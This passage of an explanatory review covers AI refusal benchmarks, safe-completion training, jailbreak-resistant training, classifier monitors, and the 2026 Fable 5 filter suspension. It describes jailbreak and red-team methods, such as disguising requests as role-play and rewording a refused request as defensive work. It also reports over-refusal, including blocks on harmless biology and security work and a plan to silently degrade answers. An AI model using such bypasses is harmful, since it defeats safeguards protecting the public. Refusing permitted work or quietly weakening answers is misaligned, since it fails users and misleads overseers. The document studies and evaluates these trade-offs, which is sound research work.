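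Nikolić and colleagues retrained a small Llama model until it refused 95.1% of school maths problems, then tested it on 1,425 questions from the humanities and social science parts of MMLU. It scored 84.6%, slightly above the 83.6% it had scored before. The team ran this test to show that the retraining hadn't damaged the model's other abilities, and it hadn't. But a maths teacher who saw only that score wouldn't know that the model refused nearly all maths problems.

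Accuracy tests can reveal blocked subjects if testers count the blocks separately for each one, as Sharma and colleagues did for chemistry.

### Newer tests for specialists

In 2026, researchers began publishing tests aimed at particular professions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 requests for help with protein design, in groups of three. Each group applies the same task to an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the requests about ordinary human proteins, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, and Grok 4.20 refused 3.0%.

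Opus 4.7's predecessor had refused only 33.3% of these harmless requests. Both versions refused every request in the riskiest group, so on this test Opus 4.7 refused many more harmless requests without blocking any more of the riskiest ones. It may be harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, but Weidener and colleagues didn't test that. Refusing all the riskiest requests wasn't clearly right either, because they also described legitimate research.

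*BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports milder results for the same model. Marshall and colleagues had experts write 398 biology requests that a public chatbot should refuse and 144 that it should answer. Most of the 52 models they tested answered more than 98% of the harmless requests. Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, and both refused more than 95% of the dangerous ones. Most of the harmless requests these two models refused were on subjects close to those of the dangerous requests.

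Opus 4.7 refused about one in five harmless biology questions on *BioTIER* and three in four on *RefusalBench*, probably because *BioTIER*'s harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, while *RefusalBench* asks for working methods. A student reading about viruses would likely be refused much less often than a scientist designing a protein. In medicine, by contrast, GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% of the open-ended questions in *HealMed* (2026), a test in nine languages.

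Marshall and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals changed over time. It refused 45.5% of the dangerous requests when they first tested it and 73.5% in July 2026, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google had apparently added a filter, because nearly all the refusals now came from the service around the model, where none had before. This is good outside evidence that a developer can stop many more dangerous requests with little effect on people asking conceptual questions. But the testers made their requests openly, without jailbreaks, so the results don't show how well the new filter resists attack.

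Over the same few weeks, GPT-5.5's refusals of dangerous requests fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Scores like these go out of date quickly, and most models in both biology tests already have successors. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports that Reflection AI's model refused 64.6% of *BioTIER*'s dangerous requests, the second-highest rate among 13 models. The model also answered slightly fewer of the harmless requests than the others did.

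*BioTIER* counts incomplete or inaccurate answers as answers, so a model could score perfectly on the harmless questions while giving poor help. Weidener and colleagues used a finer scale, and their judges counted about 20% of replies to harmless requests as refusals and roughly another 18% as partial or evasive. On the riskiest requests, half of the 18 leading models rarely refused but often gave partial help with caveats. A test that records only refusals would treat these partial replies as full answers, whether they contained a nearly complete method or only harmless background.

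## GPT-5 and training a model to answer safely instead of refusing

When a filter flags a request, it can block the answer or use a fallback. The model itself can also explain the general idea, leave out the dangerous details and suggest where a professional would find them. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this and calls the method "safe completions". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compared it with OpenAI's earlier refusal training.

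### From judging the request to judging the answer

Refusal training teaches a model to comply fully with requests it judges acceptable and to decline the rest. This works when people state their bad intentions, but with a dual-use question, the model has to guess the intention from the wording.

OpenAI's summary of the research, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, points out that someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a fireworks display could be preparing for the Fourth of July or building explosives. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, a refusal-trained model, for the electrical details of igniting a firework composition from a distance. The model did the calculation and added a list of parts when they worded the question as an engineering problem, but refused in one sentence when they asked for the same details more bluntly.

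GPT-5 declined to give specific values in response to the engineering version of the request. It told the user to follow fire-safety standards, work under a licensed technician and get the figures from the manufacturer. It also offered to write a checklist of questions for the supplier and a circuit template without numbers.

That answer is safer than o3's, but it is less helpful to an honest technician because o3 answered the question in full. An honest user gets a more helpful answer only where o3 would have refused outright.

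In the first of two training stages, a reasoning model receives each request with OpenAI's written safety policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and answers from the request alone, so it has to apply the policy without being given the text. The examples include full answers to harmless requests, general guidance where the details would be risky, and refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives.

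In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. A serious violation of the policy gets $s = 0$ and a mild one gets something in between. With some invented scores, the fireworks question might go like this:

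| Answer | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Because the two scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation. But the last row has the highest combined score. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy. Under this formula, however, an answer with a small violation can score higher than a compliant one if the violation makes it helpful enough, unless the safety grader gives borderline answers low scores.

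OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old version required the model to refuse requests that sought, or closely resembled, instructions for wrongdoing. The new one restricts answers that would make harm materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not a working method. Intent still matters in one case. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else.

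Other researchers have since worked on improving refusals themselves. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers it towards adding explanations and alternatives to its refusals.

### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair, built for the experiment, was two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two differ in many other ways, so the first pair is better evidence about the training method.

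The test used about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT use, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. A language model labelled the apparent intent of each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious. Each model answered every prompt four times. Automated graders marked each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer).

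| Change from refusal training to safe completions | Experimental pair | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on benign prompts | About the same | Higher |
| Safety on dual-use prompts | Higher | 9 points higher |
| Safety on malicious prompts | About the same | 10 points higher |
| Helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Helpfulness on malicious prompts | More than 1 point higher on the 1–4 scale | Much higher |

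In the experimental pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, where helpfulness matters least. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on the scale, so a model that learns to add explanations and alternatives will score higher even if it refuses just as often. The sorting model tended to label doubtful prompts as malicious, so some honest users probably benefit too.

The helpfulness scores also leave out a loss to honest users, because graders rated helpfulness only for safe answers. If they marked o3's full answer to the fireworks question as unsafe, the comparison doesn't include how much less useful GPT-5's answer was to a licensed technician.

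The improvement in severity is clearer. Another grader rated how harmful the unsafe answers were, and in both pairs the safe-completion model's were less harmful. On a separate set of 620 biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two experimental models were equally safe on this set, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

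The safe-completion version in the experimental pair regressed in one area, where it gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. The team thinks these extra failures were probably mild, which is what a reward that can tolerate small violations would tend to produce.

Outside reviewers also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model was which or seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The results for GPT-5 and o3 were similar. OpenAI organised this test, but the reviewers agreed with its automated graders, so the gains are unlikely to be only a product of how those graders scored answers.

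None of these tests used adaptive jailbreaks, so they don't show whether safe completions resist a determined attacker. Judging the answer instead of the request should help in principle, because an attacker can disguise a request but still needs the dangerous details in the reply. However, the attacker is trying to mislead the same model that judges the answer. OpenAI's jailbreak test of ChatGPT agent, another 2025 product, inserted known jailbreaks into a fixed set of prompts, and that kind of test is easier to pass than an adaptive one.

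### Training a model to see through a disguise

Many jailbreaks put a request inside a story or role-play, and the model answers what it would have refused if asked plainly. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained models to treat both versions alike, and they used an adaptive attacker.

The method starts with two copies of a model. One copy, the teacher, never changes and sees the plain request $x$. The other, the student, sees the disguised request $\tilde{x}$ and writes an answer. For each token $y_t$ of that answer, the training compares how likely each copy finds it, given the answer so far:

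$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student's probability and $\pi_T$ is the teacher's. Suppose the story leads the student to open with "Sure", to which it gave a 60% probability. The teacher, given the plain request, assigns that opening a probability of 1%. Then $\delta_t = \log 60 \approx 4.1$, and the training makes the opening less likely. In an older version of consistency training, the teacher writes its refusals in advance and the student copies them. In the new version, the student learns from its own answers, including its mistakes.

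Han and colleagues trained three fairly small open models on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a disguised version. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests. They also ran general tests of ability: GPQA Diamond's science questions, competition maths, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions exactly. Each cell shows the score before and after the training:

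| Model | Attack success rate | Science questions | Maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% → 0% | 40.9% → 43.4% | 89.2% → 88.6% | 84.3% → 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 1.2% | 57.1% → 37.9% | 80.8% → 59.2% | 84.1% → 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% → 0% | 62.6% → 57.6% | 90.6% → 88.4% | 74.1% → 62.1% |

The drop in successful attacks is far too large to be due to chance. But zero successes in only 83 requests is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.4%.

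The attacker was also fairly weak, and skilled people would be a much harder test. It was a seven-billion-parameter model that learned from examples of role-play jailbreaks, the same kind the defence had trained on. Its reward was based on how harmful the answer was, and a refusal scored zero. Against a model that refuses nearly everything, such an attacker gets almost no information about which ideas are promising.

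Even so, adapting made a difference. On a fixed list of jailbreaks, the old and new methods looked about equally good, with attack success rates between 0% and 4.1%. The adaptive attacker succeeded against the older method on 16.9% of requests for Qwen3-4B and 12.0% for Qwen3-8B. (Those figures come from the results table. The main text gives lower ones.)

"Minimal capability degradation" is accurate only in comparison with the older method, which cut gpt-oss-20b's score on the science questions to 3.5%. Under the new method, Qwen3-8B still lost a third of its science score and more than a quarter of its maths score, and all three models became worse at following instructions.

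The study gives no over-refusal rate for the models trained against jailbreaks. This is a serious gap because every training pair contained a harmful request, so a model could do well on this training by learning to refuse role-play in general, including harmless requests from novelists. Han and colleagues did measure refusals of harmless questions for other models, which they had trained to give safety warnings. Two of those models stayed at or above their starting scores, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.89 to 0.81. That test counts only one-sentence refusals as failures, so it would miss a long, polite reply that gives no help.

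### OpenAI's monitor for biology

OpenAI also puts filters around its models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. The monitor resembles the cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++, but its first stage is a fast classifier that flags any conversation about these subjects, whether or not it looks harmful. A slower reasoning model then works out which type of threat, if any, the answer falls under, and blocks the answer if the risk is high.

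A virologist's questions would therefore nearly always reach the second stage. This doesn't affect her if the second stage classifies them correctly. But OpenAI deliberately makes the monitor stricter than the model, so it blocks some dual-use help that the model would have given, such as troubleshooting certain laboratory experiments.

For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations while it generates an answer. If they detect a likely problem, the system pauses the answer, and a separate check determines whether to continue or stop.

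The second stage judges the answer, so it works well with safe completions. If the model gives only general guidance, the monitor can let it through. OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to miss the same things. Filters can fail too. The UK AI Security Institute got past OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

### What OpenAI reported for GPT-6

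The system card gives both robustness and over-refusal for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI measured all of these rates on the models themselves, without the monitor:

| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology jailbreaks resisted | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks resisted | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Severe biology requests handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
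| Dual-use biology requests handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless biology requests refused | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

In testing, GPT-5.6 Sol handled 94.3% of severe biology requests safely but resisted only 10.3% of the jailbreaks. A model that handles harmful requests safely can therefore still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

However, the jump from 10.3% to 98.2% exaggerates Astra's progress. Automated attackers had written those jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. Half of the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for its high score. More convincingly, OpenAI says Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adjusted to the model's replies over several turns.

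Astra scores better than GPT-5.5 in every row. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, it refuses twice as many harmless biology requests, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says Astra improved on its predecessors in both safety and helpfulness across its general safety tests. Both statements can be true because biology is a small part of what people ask about, but the biology result matters more to biologists.

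OpenAI says some of the higher robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, may come from a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

An outside test by SecureBio showed the same trend as the biology figures. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the dangerous *BioTIER* requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. On the published set of 144 harmless requests, that would mean about seven refusals instead of one or two. The test covers the model and its filters together, so it doesn't show which caused the extra refusals.

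Four private companies also tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on, and could see which stage had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that both got past OpenAI's policies and left the model capable enough to be dangerous. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them.

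### Weighing training against filters

The best argument for training is that only the model can write a partial answer. A general explanation is much better than a block for a student who wants to understand how a virus spreads, but it may be as useless as a block to a scientist who needs the exact detail that the model leaves out.

Developers can change a filter without affecting the model's other answers, which is an advantage over retraining. Han and colleagues' results show how much retraining can damage small models. OpenAI has far more data and experience and may well avoid most of that damage, but Yuan and colleagues' study can't show whether it does, because they didn't report maths or science scores for their experimental pair.

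Filters also make it easier to treat users differently. OpenAI gives verified security professionals a more permissive version of its safeguards, called Daybreak Blue. Under Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of a set of tasks that involved demonstrating a software flaw, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. Training can also provide some of this flexibility. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter set of limits, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

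Stricter filters still interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI said that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledged that the safeguards could inconvenience harmless users, and let people retry a request on a less capable model.

A recent incident is a good reason to use both safety training and filters. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's next flagship with its biology classifiers switched off. It rarely refused on a benchmark of requests for help in evading screening, although GPT-6 Astra had not shown this problem on the same test. Variants with the full production safeguards refused every time. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and a week later OpenAI supplied updated variants. The one without classifiers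 refused every request on the benchmark. A new model doesn't automatically keep its predecessor's refusals, and here the filters would have protected the public while OpenAI fixed the model.

Neither approach deals well with someone who collects many harmless-looking answers and puts them together. In its analysis of cyber threats, OpenAI warns that users can combine individually permitted steps across sessions and accounts. Partial answers could make this easier, because a hundred answers with general guidance reveal more than a hundred refusals.

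## Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters and the June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with its strictest filters to date. Three days later the US government restricted the model over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique. Anthropic said the classifier also blocked harmless programming work more often.

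### The launch filters

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to approved partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The filters are most of what separates the public product from the restricted one. Anthropic said in its launch post that they cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models.

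Anthropic wrote that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, because it had tuned them cautiously to release the model sooner. The 5% figure covers all the subjects together and includes correct blocks, so it doesn't show how often the cybersecurity filters triggered or how often harmless requests were blocked.

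A rate per session also looks very different from a rate per request. If every session contained 20 requests and flags fell on them independently, the share of requests flagged, $q$, would follow from

$$1 - (1-q)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.0026$$

or about 0.26%. That is roughly five times the 0.05% of requests that Cunningham and colleagues' filter flagged on an earlier model. The 20 is only an assumption, and Anthropic gave 5% as an upper limit, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. In an outside measurement before the launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index of ten tests, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports.

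The system card reports a much more favorable figure, with Fable 5 refusing 0.01% of harmless but sensitive prompts from 16 policy areas when tested without a system prompt. Anthropic ran this test with the fallback active, so a reply from Opus 4.8 presumably counted as an answer. If so, the refusal rate doesn't show how often users were switched to the weaker model.

Fable 5 also restricted help with developing frontier AI models, and the effects of that restriction should be counted separately from the 5%. Anthropic at first planned to give these users worse answers without telling them, so there would have been no fallback to count. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (Understanding AI) describes the outcry from researchers, who pointed out that nobody could trust a benchmark result under such a rule. Anthropic switched to a visible fallback a day after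 the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026).

### Attacks on the filters before the launch

The cybersecurity filter follows the design of Constitutional Classifiers++, with a probe that passes suspicious traffic to a second classifier. To test it, Anthropic wrote a series of offensive tasks that its older models could usually complete. If Fable 5 failed one, the likely cause was the filter and not a lack of ability. These are the main results in the system card:

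| Attacker | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final filters | A few hours, then about two days | Single questions answered within hours, longer tasks partly |
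| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One demanding task and several simpler ones |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |

The launch post's headline result, no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, appears to come from the public bounty, where participants attacked a different model. They also couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. The automated attacker's results are more informative because it could rewind and Anthropic ran it on several models. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their usual filters, compared with 5% on Fable 5.

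That is a large gain in robustness against an attacker that adapts. Anthropic didn't publish a false-positive rate for the same three systems, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from blocking more requests of every kind.

The UK institute had not finished its work at the launch. Its red team had needed only a few hours to get answers to single harmful questions, and about two more days to make the method work some of the time on multi-step tasks. Anthropic wrote that it expected the filters to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible.

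### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, which it set out in Anthropic's later post on the safeguards. The categories describe what the classifiers should do:

| Category | What belongs in it | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Work that helps attackers far more than defenders | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Potentially very harmful work that security professionals also do every day | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
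| Low-risk dual use | Work that mostly serves defence | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Ordinary programming, IT and defensive work, such as debugging | Allow |

The filter deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin includes much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one.

A simple model shows how the margin protects against jailbreaks. Let $\tau_h$ be the score above which requests are really harmful, and let the developer set the actual threshold lower, at $\tau$. The width of the margin is $m = \tau_h - \tau$. Suppose a jailbreak lowers a request's score by $d$. A request with an original score of $s$ then gets through if

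$$s - d \le \tau$$

A harmful request has $s > \tau_h$, so a jailbreak must lower its score by more than $m$ to get it past the filter. Suppose $\tau_h = 0.7$ and $\tau = 0.4$. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.15 gets a routine request that scored 0.5 past the filter, but a harmful request that scored 0.8 still scores 0.65, so the filter blocks it. Real jailbreaks don't lower every score equally, and real classifiers sometimes give harmful requests low scores, but this is roughly how Anthropic explains the idea.

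The drawback is that the filter blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7, whether or not anyone is attacking. The margin also leads to alarming reports about minor bypasses. Someone who gets a routine request past the filter has technically found a jailbreak, even if it only gives them help that Anthropic would have preferred to allow.

Requests to search for software flaws are especially hard to classify. Anthropic treats a search as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find the flaw, and as low-risk if they could. But a classifier has to judge a request before anyone knows what flaws the code contains. And as other developers release better models, some searches move from high-risk to low-risk even if Fable 5 doesn't change.

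### Complaints from security professionals

Security researchers began complaining within a day of the launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team said that Fable 5 rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, TechCrunch). The filter's sensitivity became a running joke among security workers who couldn't get help with basic defensive tasks, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

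These are anecdotes, and people post about refusals more often than about answers. In a small test, the anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 ordinary exam questions from MMLU to Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool. The filters blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Anthropic has since narrowed its biology filters.

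None of the 15 questions on computer security triggered a block. With so few questions, that result is still compatible with a true block rate of up to 18%. It does suggest that the cybersecurity filter reacts more to practical work, such as giving the model a piece of code, than to the subject itself. If so, an exam would miss most of what security professionals complained about.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the launch by arguing that critics were comparing it with the wrong alternative. Anthropic was never going to release Mythos to everyone, so without strict filters the public would have had Opus 4.8 for every request instead of about 5% of them. He is right about the average user, but someone who works full-time in security may be sent to Opus 4.8 for far more than 5% of requests. Anthropic reports that the filters trigger so consistently on cybersecurity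 tasks that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8, so security workers gained little from the release on the tasks where the new model was strongest.

### The suspension

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied largely on unnamed sources.

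The two sides describe Friday differently. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received the formal order, an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Willison (2026), who had left a script running to test his access, lost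 it at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account the next day, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown a way around the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's full cyber abilities. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks called it inconsistent for Anthropic to dismiss a bypass as minor after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

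This argument has some force, because if a dangerous model is safe to sell only with its filters, a credible report of a flaw in them deserves an urgent response. It is also hard to establish within a day how widely a new technique works. The UK institute had needed only about two days to extend a method for single questions into one that sometimes worked on longer tasks.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the technique was narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already public and that other available models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have gaps of this kind, so recalling models over them would halt releases across the industry.

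### How dangerous the bypass was

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

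Anthropic ran those tests itself while it was trying to get the suspension lifted. The best outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic gave her the research paper and asked for her opinion. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a report in The Atlantic quoted by Willison. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

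By Moussouris's account, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused their first request but accepted a differently worded one for ordinary defensive work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and check the fixes every day, and she argued that removing the model's ability to do this would make it worse at defensive work.

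SC Media reported that a group of security leaders headed by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, also asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5's abilities were good but not unique. Their request shows how much defenders valued the model, but it adds little evidence about the technique, because Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the paper.

The evidence favours Anthropic and Moussouris on the danger, because an attacker who can get the same output from a small, cheap model gains almost nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5. But the filter made a mistake by Anthropic's own standards. In its list of categories, the company classes exploit development as high-risk dual use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The one demonstration is at least close to that. Anthropic described the technique as a borderline case that exposed only routine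 defensive work. That description fits the search for known flaws better than the exploit code, which Anthropic's statement of 12 June hadn't mentioned.

The administration withdrew the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He gave no figures for how those risks had changed.

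### The repair

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. When it announced the model's return, Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers it missed weren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

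This is more direct evidence of a trade-off than a comparison between two different models would be. Anthropic reported changing only the filter, and that change stopped one attack more often but also blocked more legitimate work. The company had a strong commercial reason not to disclose that it was blocking more legitimate work.

Moussouris had predicted something close to this, writing that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defence. She was too pessimistic about the fix, since a classifier could block the reported technique, but she was right that blocking it would make the product less useful for ordinary repair work.

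To put a price on the repair, an outsider would want to know how many extra harmless requests the filter blocks for each extra attack it stops:

$$\text{price} = \frac{N_h\,(f_1 - f_0)}{N_a\,(b_1 - b_0)}$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of harmless requests in a day and $N_a$ is the number of attempts to use the technique. The false-positive rate is $f_0$ before the repair and $f_1$ after it, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the corresponding shares of attempts that the filter blocks. Suppose people send a million harmless coding requests and make 100 attempts a day, and the repair raises the share of attempts blocked from 0% to 99%. If the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, the filter blocks 5,000 more harmless requests a day, or about 50 for each attempt it stops. If the rate rises only to 2.05%, it blocks about five more for each attempt it stops.

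Anthropic published only one of these six quantities, $b_1$, and only as "over 99%". It didn't report the number of trials, how much the wording varied between them, or any attack designed against the new classifier. Without such an attack, the 99% figure has the same weakness as the fixed tests that Nasr and colleagues criticised. Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Their assessment is useful support for the filters as a whole, but it doesn't measure the difference between the old and new versions.

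The tradeoff also depends on how much harm each blocked attempt would have caused. If Anthropic is right that weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report, stopping 99 attempts a day prevents very little harm. In that case, the fix inconvenienced honest programmers, and its main practical benefit was that the government let the model return.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report covered an earlier repair more fully, giving both error rates for a biology classifier before and after retraining. Anthropic could have reported both rates here too, using a fixed sample of coding sessions.

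After the model's return, C, C++ and Rust developers complained that the filter kept switching them to Opus during routine tasks. *False Positives*, an article on the news site it-daily, reports that the word "unsafe" in a project could alone trigger the filter, although it is a normal part of Rust. These reports fit Anthropic's warning, but similar complaints had come in before the repair, so they don't show how much the repair added to the problem.

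David Bianco of the security group Cisco Talos calls such drawbacks a safety penalty. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) cites the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. When the company's staff tried to investigate with their usual cloud model, it refused, and switching to an openly available one delayed the response. Bianco doesn't name the model that refused, so the case isn't evidence about Fable 5, but it does show that a false positive that would be a small annoyance on another day can be harmful in an emergency.

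He argues that attackers face no such penalty because they can choose models that don't refuse. That argument is weaker the further open models lag behind. As long as Mythos can do things that no open model can, the filters on Fable 5 keep some capabilities from attackers. As the gap closes, the filters protect less but still delay defenders just as much.

The trade-off needn't stay as bad as it was in July. In its system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic says that it widened the safety margin again but that the filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Better classifiers explain only part of that drop, because the company had also changed which uses it allowed. And since the comparison is with the June launch, it doesn't show how the newer filters compare with the repaired ones.

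### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the dispute came from the lack of an agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic has proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informative, to CJS-4, for a critical one. Each step up should be several times as serious as the last. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

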